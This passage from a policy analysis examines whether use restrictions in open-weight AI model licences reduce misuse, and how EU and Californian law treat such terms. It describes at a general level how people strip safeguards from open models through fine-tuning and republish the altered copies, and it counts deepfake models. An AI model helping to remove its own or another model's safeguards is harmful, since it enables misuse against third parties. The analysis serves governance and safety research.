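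The 35.5% depends heavily on how one reads the licences. When the researchers applied a compatibility table from the European Commission, which does not cover the special terms of AI licences, the figure fell to 3.2%. Many of the applications may contain no copy of the model, because a line of code can fetch it from Hugging Face when the program starts. A developer who distributes only that line may have no duty to attach the model's licence. Neither audit covered how people use the applications, so one with the wrong licence file may still be harmless, such as a translation tool.

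These audits are therefore weak evidence about bans and better evidence about positive duties. A 90% compliance rate among companies is believable for a ban on something that would embarrass them anyway, but much less so for a duty to keep logs or report incidents, which a company can neglect without meaning any harm. The gap between GitHub and Hugging Face offers some hope, because the licences are the same on both sites. Software developers have had decades to form the habit of including a licence file, and people who share models could form it too.

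### What public misuse shows

Misuse of image generators is unusually easy to count, because people share the altered models openly. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models that users had tagged as depicting celebrities on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. The researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 models that imitated real people. They found that 96% depicted women, and saw no sign that any had consented.

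Many of these models' descriptions hint that they are for making sexual images, though not all of the models are. Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, but the rule applies to the images on its pages, so a model can stay on the site if its sample images are not sexual. Hawkins and colleagues think many of the models violate the intent of the site's terms, though not their wording.

Some users also violate the terms. Civitai lets people offer payment for a custom image or model. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 such requests made over 14 months and identified 323 that sought deepfakes of real people. At least 24 of those included example images that the site had rated as mature. A fifth of requesters made about half of all requests, and deepfake requests were even more concentrated. A few persistent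 users can therefore do much of the harm, and a rule is least likely to deter them.

The same site also has the best example of a rule that seems to work. Civitai bans photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model designed to produce them. The company says it blocked 400 attempts to upload models intended for child abuse material. Civitai checks for these models, and the law punishes the people who make them. Some of those people have surely moved to private channels, so the effect is probably smaller than it appears from the public pages.

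For language models, the nearest measure is the number of published versions with the safeguards removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads, though a few popular ones raise that average. Hugging Face had flagged 16.5% of them under its content policy. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies from January 2024 to March 2026. New originals appeared at about 89 a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards.

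These numbers measure supply, and some of the demand is innocent, coming from novelists as well as security researchers. 10a Labs also found 1,643 GitHub projects that used or recommended such models. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, and the rest could serve innocent or malicious purposes.

The counts also allow a rough comparison between licences. By 10a Labs' percentages, Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models each account for about three in ten of the altered versions. Llama's policy has forbidden the removal of safety measures since at least version 3.2, whereas McDuff and colleagues list Qwen among the families without use restrictions. If the ban had much effect, one might expect far fewer altered versions of Llama than of Qwen. But the comparison does not adjust for each family's popularity over time, so it cannot rule out a modest effect.

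### Switching to another model

The compliance rate has to account for people who obey a licence by switching to another model, and someone who dislikes a restriction has plenty of alternatives. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of 500 leading models had permissive licences. Another 17.8% had use restrictions in the licence itself, and Google's Gemma models, 3.4% of the total, had a separate use policy.

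If half of the people the licence stops in the everyday case do the same thing with an unrestricted model of similar ability, the licence removes 18% of the harm rather than 36%. A provider that looked only at its own model would miss this, because misuse of that model would still have fallen by 36%.

Switching to an unrestricted model matters less when the licensed model is far better, but that lead is usually brief. It also matters less when the licence requires something that improves the product. A bank would probably want to supervise its agents whichever model it used, though little of the resulting safety would then be due to the licence.

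Partnership on AI says that strict terms may drive users away from the safest models and so reduce investment in them. That could happen if careful providers wrote restrictive licences and careless ones used the permissive MIT licence. For now, careful providers don't always choose stricter licences than careless ones, since providers choose their licences for many reasons.

### Indirect effects

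Supporters of use restrictions can fairly object that a calculation about lawsuits misses much of what licences do. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce most of the terms, but they accept that the terms can signal what the provider considers acceptable. They have also seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. A corporate user may give in to such a threat even if it would win in court, because litigation is slow and expensive.

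Norms can influence people even without a threat of enforcement. Some machine-learning researchers have described training a model on a competitor's output as "stealing", although the law on this is unsettled. Henderson and Lemley also cite a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained a model on ChatGPT's output, which Google denied. Both examples concern commercial terms, but people who take those seriously probably respect a ban on malware too. Such norms may also influence people an attacker asks for help. A freelance programmer who would ignore a vague request in a licence might refuse work that the licence plainly forbids.

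Public bodies can strengthen the norm through their recommendations. According to McDuff and colleagues, PEReN, a French government centre for digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licences do not allow unethical use.

Clear terms can also help hosts decide what to remove. Partnership on AI suggests that hosting services could list the licences whose terms are specific enough to act on when a provider requests a takedown. This would work better for a ban on publishing versions without safeguards, which a host can check, than for a ban on how people use a model privately.

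A licence might also help in court cases that do not rest on it. If a company clicked to accept a duty to keep a model's safeguards, removed them and then harmed someone, the victim's lawyer could use the acceptance as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A prosecutor could make a similar argument about intent. This evidence would rarely decide a case, since people who write ransomware usually leave stronger evidence of their intent.

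All these effects should be counted in the compliance rates, which they raise mostly for companies and careless individuals. Raising the compliance of careless individuals from 40% to 60% would remove another 4% of the harm in the everyday case and another 0.6% in the mass-casualty case.

### How terms can make things worse

Bans on removing safeguards, such as Llama 3.2's, can also stop researchers from testing a model's safety. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, claiming that their work broke the terms of service. Honest researchers are easy to deter, because they publish under their own names and have employers who worry about lawsuits.

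A provider could avoid most of this drawback by exempting good-faith research. Attackers would gain almost nothing from the exemption, because they already ignore the ban.

Broad bans can also block useful work. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a complete ban on medical diagnosis, which could do real harm if many providers adopted it. A small clinic might give up a tool that helps its patients, while a fraudulent online doctor kept using it.

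The more serious danger for systemic risk is that licence terms give false assurance. When NTIA asked in 2024 whether open models could reduce equity in areas such as health care and policing, Meta replied partly by pointing to the high-risk uses that Llama 2's policy prohibited. NTIA's report mentioned a possible rule requiring a government agency to review and approve licences before a provider released the weights. An agency could review a licence thoroughly and still learn little about the danger, because the wording hardly affects what a determined attacker does.

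Providers can mislead themselves in the same way. If a provider would have withheld a model but releases it because the licence removes 5% of the risk, the overall effect is to create the other 95%.

### Safeguards inside the weights

McDuff and colleagues expect that some developers who cannot track whether people follow their licences will instead try to make models perform badly in dangerous fields. This safeguard is part of the weights, so it is copied with them and works against people who have never seen the licence.

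Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a promising method in 2026. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which it substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, although one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for whole technical fields than for behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, and researchers do not yet know how well it can limit hacking skills, which defenders also need. People can still undo any safeguard with enough further training, so the practical aim is to make that slow and expensive.

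Built-in safeguards are also much easier to test than licences. Before release, a provider can hire skilled people to attack a safeguard and record how much time, data and computing power they need to defeat it. These tests can miss a better attack, but they produce figures that others can check. A provider has no comparable way to test a licence, because it cannot measure in advance whether terrorists would obey the terms.

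A partial safeguard can remove more harm than a licence when determined attackers account for most of the risk. In the mass-casualty case, a safeguard that stopped 30% of determined attackers and nobody else would remove 28.5% of the harm, almost six times as much as the licence. For everyday misuse, it would remove 15%, less than half of what the licence does.

This calculation assumes, however, that every attacker has to defeat the safeguard alone. In practice, one skilled person or team can remove it and publish the altered model, which people without that skill can then use. 10a Labs found that people repackaged each original altered model 2.4 times on average, and that three accounts had made 52% of the copies.

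## What EU and Californian law expects of licence terms

A provider must assess and reduce a very capable model's systemic risks before publishing it in the European Union. The AI Act states this duty in general terms, and the Code of Practice gives the details. Licence terms are a small part of the Code's many measures, and the Code does not specify how much they count towards meeting the duty. A narrower Californian law requires some providers to include a specific term in their licences.

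### Which models the EU rules cover

According to the European Commission, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is as capable as the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can then argue that the model is less capable than presumed.

A provider can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explains that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its provider must keep assessing and reducing. A strict licence therefore can't exempt a model from the EU's rules on systemic risk. The licence can count only later, when the provider shows how it manages the risk.

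Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so whoever does it will normally have no duties under this part of the Act. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes. This suggests that a provider should foresee the effects of small ones, though the Commission doesn't say so in the guidelines.

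The European Commission points out that the voluntary Code adds no duties to those in the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, states in the objectives of its *Code of Practice* (2025) that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The experts who led the work on the safety chapter expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 providers, although they warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years.

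### The decision to go ahead

Signatories to the Code write their safety framework before they release a model. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain which results they would accept. Each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable. Because the tiers depend mainly on capability, a licence doesn't change a model's tier.

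The same measure requires a safety margin in case the estimate is wrong. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance when someone connects it to better tools, or testers may have failed to bring out everything it can do. The margin must also allow for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

Measure 4.2 then permits the provider to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the provider must first ensure they "are and will remain acceptable". It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, "as necessary". The Code's example of a restriction is a change to the licence or usage terms. The provider must also put safeguards in place and carry out another round of assessment.

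If a provider responds to a bad result by rewriting the licence, it has to estimate the risk again under the new terms. It can publish the model only if that estimate passes.

Suppose a provider sets its limit for mass-casualty risk at 100 on some scale and estimates 103 for a model without use restrictions. If a licence removed 4.9% of the harm, as in the invented example in the previous section, the estimate would fall to about 98, just below the limit. With a 10% safety margin it rises to about 108, and the provider may not go ahead. (The Code prescribes neither a formula nor the size of the margin, and it accepts estimates in words as well as numbers.)

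### Whether a licence counts as a safeguard

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the provider releases the model. With open weights, an attacker can keep trying on a private copy for as long as they can pay for the computing, so the same safeguard has to withstand much more than it would in a hosted model.

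The measure's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse requests, and staging access, for instance by keeping the weights private at first. Licence terms are not among the examples, but the list is open-ended.

A provider that relied on its licence would also have to show that the licence works. The testing appendix of the European Commission's chapter requires signatories to test safeguards more thoroughly the more a decision depends on them. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model. A provider can't test a licence this way, so it would have little to put in that part of its report.

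A provider would gain very little by arguing that a licence limits the release and isn't a safeguard, so the robustness rule doesn't apply. Measure 4.2 gives this argument some support, because it lists licence changes separately from safety mitigations. But the new assessment must still reflect how the licence will actually affect the risk, and the safety margin covers errors in the assessment as well as failures of safeguards.

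### Learning about breaches

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to keep gathering information after release. One suggested method is "collecting relevant information about breaches of the model's use restrictions" and about resulting incidents. Other suggested methods suit open weights at least as well, such as searching software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of the model, or letting people report problems anonymously.

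Amazon has signed the Code, and versions of its Ergo model with circumvented safeguards were on Hugging Face the day after Ergo's release. If Ergo counts as a model with systemic risk, Amazon should be recording breaches of this kind. A signatory must also send the AI Office a Model Report justifying its decision to release, and update it if later events seriously undermine the justification. Most of what Amazon learned about Ergo this way would be useful only for the next release.

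Signatories also promise to report serious incidents within two days if their model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These periods start when the provider learns of the model's involvement, and a provider of open weights may never learn of it.

Measure 3.5 also eases one drawback of strict licences. Signatories must give a number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate legally against them for testing it or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions such as following the provider's procedure for disclosing security flaws. If one of them removed the model's safeguards, the signatory could hardly enforce a licence term banning this, but it has not promised other researchers the same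 protection.

### A licence that attackers will ignore

The Code has no express rule about licences that dangerous users are likely to ignore. What follows is an inference from the measures above.

Suppose a provider finds a model's weapons risk acceptable only if people obey the licence's ban on weapons work, but expects would-be weapons builders to ignore it. Measure 4.2 requires the provider to assess the risk with the licence in place, so it must count only the compliance it expects. Measure 4.1 adds a margin in case that estimate is too optimistic. Unless the provider has other safeguards that would survive open release, it can't honestly find the risk acceptable, and Measure 4.2 then forbids it to publish the weights.

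Measure 4.2 also lists withdrawal and recall, but neither would retrieve copies already downloaded, so the provider has to decide whether the risk is acceptable before it publishes the weights. If it decides not to publish them, it could still offer the model through its own servers, provided the risk were acceptable in that form.

This inference has limits. The provider sets its own acceptance criteria, and it may sincerely conclude that the risk is acceptable without use restrictions and publish under any licence. The drafters presumably also mentioned licences in Measure 4.2 because changing one can sometimes be enough to make the risk acceptable. This could happen when the people whose behaviour matters are likely to comply. For example, a provider might limit a gated download to laboratories it has checked, or require companies to supervise a model where most of the danger comes from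 careless deployment.

Mistral has signed the Code, and the licence for its latest release, Large 4, has no use restrictions, not even on attacking other people's computers. Under the rule, if Large 4 has systemic risk, Mistral must have found that risk acceptable without relying on the licence. Its plan to strengthen the safeguards in the coming months could not support that finding, because the weights are already public.

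### When a rival has already published

A provider may argue that its release adds little risk because a rival has already published a model just as capable. The Code allows a restricted form of this argument. A provider that can show its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model" can skip some duties, such as outside evaluation before release.

A model can qualify as a reference if it reached the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. A later model can qualify only if its provider completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report. A provider relying on the reference must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks unacceptable.

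A rival's open release doesn't automatically meet these conditions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, came out after July 2025. Its developer, Moonshot, is not on the Commission's list of signatories, so a competitor could not assume that Moonshot had done the assessment or submitted a report. The competitor could download Kimi's weights, but under the Code it would also need the other information required for the full assessment.

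DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, is old enough to serve as the reference model. But the provider's new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor differences that add no material risk. A model near the frontier in late 2026 would score too far above R1 to meet this condition. The provider must also foresee no materially different way its model could cause harm compared with the reference, and allow a wide margin where it knows little about the reference.

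Without such conditions, one reckless release could exempt every later model of equal ability. The conditions also make the exemption temporary. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped, but open weights would already be in circulation by then.

Other parts of the Code do take rivals' models into account. The European Commission's chapter lets signatories consider the abilities of other available models when they analyse a risk, so a provider can argue that its model's marginal risk is low. The provider still has to make its own assessment. The chapter also exempts a model from the rules against theft of weights if at least one open-weight model is more capable.

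### How mandatory use policies left the Code

Early drafts of the Code gave licence terms a much larger role. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition, took part in the drafting. According to its account, *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*, these drafts required providers to have an acceptable use policy and to prohibit certain uses.

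A licence that forbids certain uses does not meet the Open Source Definition, so developers would have had to choose between following the Code and calling their models open source. The organisation raised this problem after the first draft. The second draft did not fix it, and the organisation and similar groups then wrote to the chairs of the drafting groups. The third draft, released on 11 March 2025, made acceptable use policies optional and dropped the expectation that open-source developers would prohibit particular downstream uses.

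The organisation claims credit for this. The timing is consistent with that, but the drafters received more than 1,600 written submissions, and other objections may have pushed them in the same direction.

One of the Open Source Initiative's arguments was that nobody could enforce the restrictions, because downstream users could remove them or ignore the policy. That is a good reason not to make every provider write such a policy, and an equally good reason not to let a provider rely on one. If attackers will ignore the terms, a model that is too dangerous to publish under the MIT licence is also too dangerous to publish under a restrictive licence.

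The final Code is consistent with both conclusions, because it lets providers leave uses unrestricted but doesn't excuse open-weight providers from the decision in Measure 4.2. The AI Act keeps traces of the earlier approach. It requires providers to tell companies that build on a model about its acceptable use policies, unless the open-source exemption applies.

### What counts as an open-source licence

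The exemption is fairly modest. A provider that qualifies does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model and, if it is based outside the EU, does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, charge nothing for the model, and choose a free and open-source licence. The table applies the European Commission's guidelines to some common terms.

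| Licence term | Compatible with the exemption? | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes | 80, 82 |
| Users must share altered versions on comparable terms | Yes | 80, 84 |
| Users must pass an identity check before downloading | Yes, if it is a reasonable security measure and does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin | 79 |
| No use in applications that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights | Yes, if the restriction is specific and proportionate | 84 |
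| Research or non-commercial use only | No | 83 |
| Separate licence above a certain number of users, as for Llama 2 | No | 83 |
| Separate contract for hosting companies, as for Mistral Large 4 | Probably not | 83 |

A provider can require an identity check before download without losing open-source status. Under paragraph 87 of the guidelines, it may use any personal data it collects only to keep the model secure, without any commercial gain.

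Paragraphs 80 and 84 are hard to reconcile. Under paragraph 80, the licence should allow use "without any restrictions" apart from those on attribution and redistribution, but paragraph 84 lets the provider forbid dangerous uses. Paragraph 80 is probably the general rule and paragraph 84 an exception for narrow safety terms, since paragraph 84 begins from the rule that a licence must "generally permit use for any purpose".

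On that reading, a licence that bans making nerve agents keeps the exemption. One with BigScience's ban on disparaging other people probably doesn't, because that ban covers much harmless speech. A ban on policing and immigration uses is harder to classify, because it addresses a risk to fundamental rights but also excludes whole groups of users, and the guidelines forbid terms that unfairly target particular categories of users.

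A licence could therefore count as open source for the European Commission and still fail the Open Source Definition, which has no safety exception. The Commission's guidelines show how it intends to apply the AI Act, but they don't bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The most capable models, those with systemic risk, do not get the exemption whatever their licence. Their providers therefore have the same duties under the AI Act whether they choose MIT or add a ban on weapons work. The conflict between the two paragraphs mainly affects developers of smaller models, whose licences matter much less to large-scale harm.

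### Licences that exclude Europe

One kind of licence term can change who is legally responsible for a model even if nobody obeys it. Suppose an American company supplies a model to a Canadian customer, who builds it into a product and sells it in France. Under paragraph 58 of the guidelines, the model has reached the EU market, and the American company would normally be its provider there.

Paragraph 59 makes an exception if the model's developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU. The Canadian company then becomes the provider and takes on the duties. For a model with systemic risk, these would include a full risk assessment of a model the company did not train and may not fully understand.

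It is less clear how this works for weights on a public website. The guidelines treat the first upload for direct download on the EU market as placing the model on that market, and they don't specify whether a licence term excluding the EU is enough if people there can still download the weights. A provider that also blocked downloads from the EU would have a stronger case.

Either way, the exclusion shifts legal duties but does little to reduce the danger. A criminal group can still download the weights outside the EU and attack a European hospital from there, and the licence makes it harder for the EU's regulator to hold the original provider to account.

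### Signatories and enforcement

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. They include Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which have all published open weights, as well as Anthropic and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list, so the Code's commitments do not cover several of the most widely used families of open-weight models.

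Companies that haven't signed the Code still have to comply with the AI Act if they place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. They must show the AI Office how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with those in the Code. The European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It may reduce fines for signatories based on the promises they have kept.

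The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the timeline in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

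It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers on an open-weight model. Requests for information can remain confidential, and the guidelines set out a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" that starts with informal contact. For published weights, a fine is more useful than a recall order because it can influence whether a provider publishes its next model.

### California's AI Transparency Act

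California's law instead concerns how people can tell whether AI made an image, video or sound recording. The state enacted the AI Transparency Act as Senate Bill 942 in September 2024. It is separate from the state's similarly named 2025 law on the most advanced models. An October 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, moved the AI Transparency Act's starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day the Commission's powers began.

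The Act applies to providers of generative systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users or visitors. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure identifying the provider and the system in the images, video and audio their systems produce. They must also let users add a visible label and offer a free tool that checks whether their system made a given file.

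A customer who runs the system independently could switch off the disclosures. To prevent this, the Act, as amended in 2025, requires a provider that licenses its system to bind the licensee by contract to keep the system able to add them. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A provider that breaks the Act risks a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can also ask a court to order a licensee to stop using the system.

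This works well enough when a software company licenses an image generator to an advertising agency, because the provider knows the agency and can contact it, and the agency has good reason to follow the licence terms.

The Act suits open-weight models poorly. The MIT and Apache licences neither require users to keep a labelling function nor let the provider revoke permission when they remove it, so a provider covered by the Act could not rely on either licence alone. It is also hard to tell when a downloaded model has a million monthly users, because nobody counts them. The provider has to revoke a licence only once it knows of a change, so it has little reason to look for one.

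Unlike a private licence, the Act puts the licensee under a statutory duty to stop, which public lawyers can enforce at public expense. The duty still applies only to licensees. Someone who downloaded an altered copy with no terms attached could argue that there was no licence to revoke.

From 1 January 2027, the 2025 amendment also prohibits websites that offer generative systems or their weights for download from knowingly making available a system that lacks the required disclosures. This rule is probably more effective for open weights than the licence clause, because a site like Hugging Face can remove a file whether or not anyone has agreed to a licence.

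A provider may find it hard to comply with California's law and also keep the EU's open-source exemption. Paragraph 81 of the Commission's guidelines requires an open-source licence to let people modify the model freely, but California requires a licence term that limits one kind of modification. The exception in paragraph 84 may not help, because it refers to restrictions on how the model is used, not on how it is modified.

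These rules may change again. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, reports that open-source developers recently persuaded California's lawmakers to revise proposals that did not suit the way they work. In Slater's view, many such proposals are based on the assumption that one company controls a product's distribution and can govern what happens downstream. The licence clause in the AI Transparency Act is based on the same assumption, so providers should check the current code for amendments from the 2026 session before relying on the 2025 wording.

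The Act is relevant to large-scale harm mostly as a model for other laws. Its disclosures could make some manipulation campaigns easier to expose, but they have no bearing on weapons or cyberattacks. Its revocation rule would be a poor fit for models with more dangerous abilities, because revoking a licence 96 hours after discovering a breach is far too late if the breach was a biological attack.

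### Whether a US government could forbid publication

The First Amendment could prevent a federal or state government from banning the publication of dangerous weights. US courts almost never allow the government to block speech before publication, so much depends on whether weights count as speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that they generally do not, because weights serve mainly as instructions for machines, whereas programmers also use source code to express ideas to each other. A July 2024 article in Lawfare argues instead that language models are made from expression and are models of it, so a law restricting them should have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) regards the question as unsettled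 and recommends that any system of government licences for weights include First Amendment protections regardless. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A rule limited to a few demonstrably dangerous abilities, with quick access to a judge, would probably be more likely to survive a court challenge than a general ban. The First Amendment does not, however, oblige any provider to publish weights.

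## The argument for declining to release

The EU's Code binds only the providers that sign it, but any provider of a very capable model may face the moral question behind its acceptance test. The provider may expect companies to follow its licence and the most dangerous users to ignore it. The argument for withholding the weights in that case runs as follows:

1. A provider should release a model's weights only if the residual risk is tolerable.
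2. A licence lowers that risk only as far as people obey it.
3. The provider can foresee that the people who would do most of the harm won't obey it.
4. Nobody can undo the release.
5. No lesser measure makes the risk tolerable.
6. The provider should therefore withhold the weights.

The conclusion applies to a provider's own decision about a particular model, not to a government ban. The provider may still offer the model through its own servers if the risk of doing so is tolerable.

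### The release rule

A simple rule combines these premises. The provider should release the weights only if

R(1 − e) + m ≤ T

R is the harm the provider expects from the release if the licence has no use restrictions but all other safeguards are in place. Use restrictions reduce that harm by a fraction e, which depends on who would cause the harm and how many of them would comply. The safety margin is m, and T is the highest tolerable level of harm. R, m and T need the same unit, such as expected deaths per year.

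If R = 10, m = 1 and T = 8 (all invented values), the provider may release in the earlier example of everyday misuse. The licence removed 36% of the harm there, so the left side is 10 × 0.64 + 1 = 7.4, which is below T. In the mass-casualty example, the licence removed only about 5%, so the left side is about 10 × 0.95 + 1 = 10.5, which is above T, and the provider should not release. With these values, the licence has to remove at least 30% of the harm before the provider may release.

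The answer also changes with the other numbers:

| Case | R | e | m | T | Left side | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday misuse | 10 | 0.36 | 1 | 8 | 7.4 | Yes |
| Mass-casualty attacks | 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 8 | 10.5 | No |
| Less dangerous model | 6 | 0.05 | 1 | 8 | 6.7 | Yes |
| More dangerous model | 20 | 0.36 | 1 | 8 | 13.8 | No |
| Stricter limit | 10 | 0.36 | 1 | 6 | 7.4 | No |
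| Looser limit | 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 11 | 10.5 | Yes |
| Wider margin | 10 | 0.36 | 2 | 8 | 8.4 | No |

A licence that removes 5% of the harm will rarely change the decision to release. With m = 1 and T = 8, a model passes without use restrictions if R is at most 7, and with them if R is at most about 7.4, so the licence matters only for models between those limits. If the licence removes 36% of the harm, the upper limit rises to about 10.9. Use restrictions can therefore make a substantial difference where most of the harm would come from people who comply with them.

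The rule still allows the open release, under any licence, of a model with a low enough R. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models, makes a similar distinction in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Uncertainty about e affects the decision mainly through the margin. Suppose the provider thinks e is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. At the average of 0.3, expected harm plus the margin is exactly 8, which permits release. But if e is actually 0.1, expected harm is 9 before any margin is added. To cover that case, the provider needs a margin of 2, which raises the total at the average to 9 and rules out release.

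A provider can also go wrong by estimating R and e separately. If there are more determined attackers than it expected, R is higher and e is lower. Suppose there is an even chance that R is 6 and e is 0.5, or that R is 14 and e is 0.1. The remaining harm, R(1 − e), is 3 in the first case and 12.6 in the second, for an average of 7.8. Using the average R of 10 and the average e of 0.3 gives only 7. A provider whose limit on acceptable harm falls between 7 and 7.8 would then release a model it should withhold.

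### Who decides what is tolerable

Other industries have had to put a number on T. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US aviation guidance allows failures that prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI companies typically set no such numbers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They mostly define their limits by what a model can do.

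The tolerable level may also depend on whether the harm would come from one event or many. Under the Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues cite, an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 10,000 times less likely than one that kills ten. The limit on expected deaths is therefore 100 times stricter for the larger accident. A provider that followed this approach would use a much lower T for a pandemic than for a thousand separate frauds that did the same total damage.

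Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set such limits, because the harm falls on people outside the company. The same objection applies to the EU's Code, which leaves the choice to the provider. But a provider can't avoid choosing, since it accepts some level of risk when it publishes the weights, whether or not anyone has written that level down. It can at least set T before it sees the test results, so that it can't decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable.

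A fixed limit gives the company a new temptation to underestimate R. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, dividing an attack into stages, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, and asking different assessors about each. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily steer the total towards the answer the company wants.

It is harder to decide whether benefits may offset the harm. Koessler and colleagues hold that benefits should always count when setting the risk limit. They read the common advice to ignore benefits above that limit as applying later, when a provider uses the limit to decide on a release. This division seems right. Society accepts more risk from useful activities, but if a provider could count the benefits again when deciding, an enthusiastic one could justify exceeding any limit. A release also often benefits different people from those an attack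 would kill.

The most serious objection to the rule is that nobody can estimate R well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies and governments each hold information the other lacks. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform release decisions without determining them. If R could be three times higher or lower than the estimate, the difference between 7.4 and 10.5 means little.

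Their alternative is to work backwards from the risk limit to the capabilities that would exceed it, and test for those. This is more practical, but for open-weight models the tests are often missing. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of their proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. A provider that hasn't done the tests has no basis for saying that R is low.

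### How sure the forecast has to be

Even researchers sympathetic to openness accept that dangerous users will often break licence terms. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the benefits of open models at length, but calls use restrictions hard to enforce and "easy for malicious actors to ignore". The dispute is over how confident a provider has to be before it declines to release a model for this reason.

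A provider that declines to release a model is guessing how strangers would use it, and lawful users suffer a real loss because of crimes nobody has committed. But releasing the model also depends on a guess about those strangers, namely that enough of them will comply with the licence. The provider can reasonably act on weaker evidence than the near-certainty a court needs to convict someone, because keeping its own weights is not a punishment.

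The release rule also makes the forecast easier. With R = 10, m = 1 and T = 8, the provider only has to judge whether the licence will remove at least 30% of the harm, not prove that every attacker will disobey it. Assume, as in the earlier example, that the licence stops 90% of harmful use by companies, 40% by careless individuals and 2% by determined attackers, and that companies do one and a half times as much harm as careless individuals. The licence then removes less than 30% of the harm if determined attackers account for more than about 59% of it. A provider can be fairly confident that their share is higher than this for biological weapons, but it is probably far lower for bad medical advice.

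Providers already make forecasts of this kind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reviews how major developers describe the attackers they worry about. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, sets out a more detailed scheme for open models. It divides users into four groups by skill and resources, from ordinary users to actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. A release reaches all four groups at once, and less skilled users can use versions that more skilled users have altered.

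The provider should also count a licence's indirect effects in e, but it can't assume that e is high just because the wording is strict.

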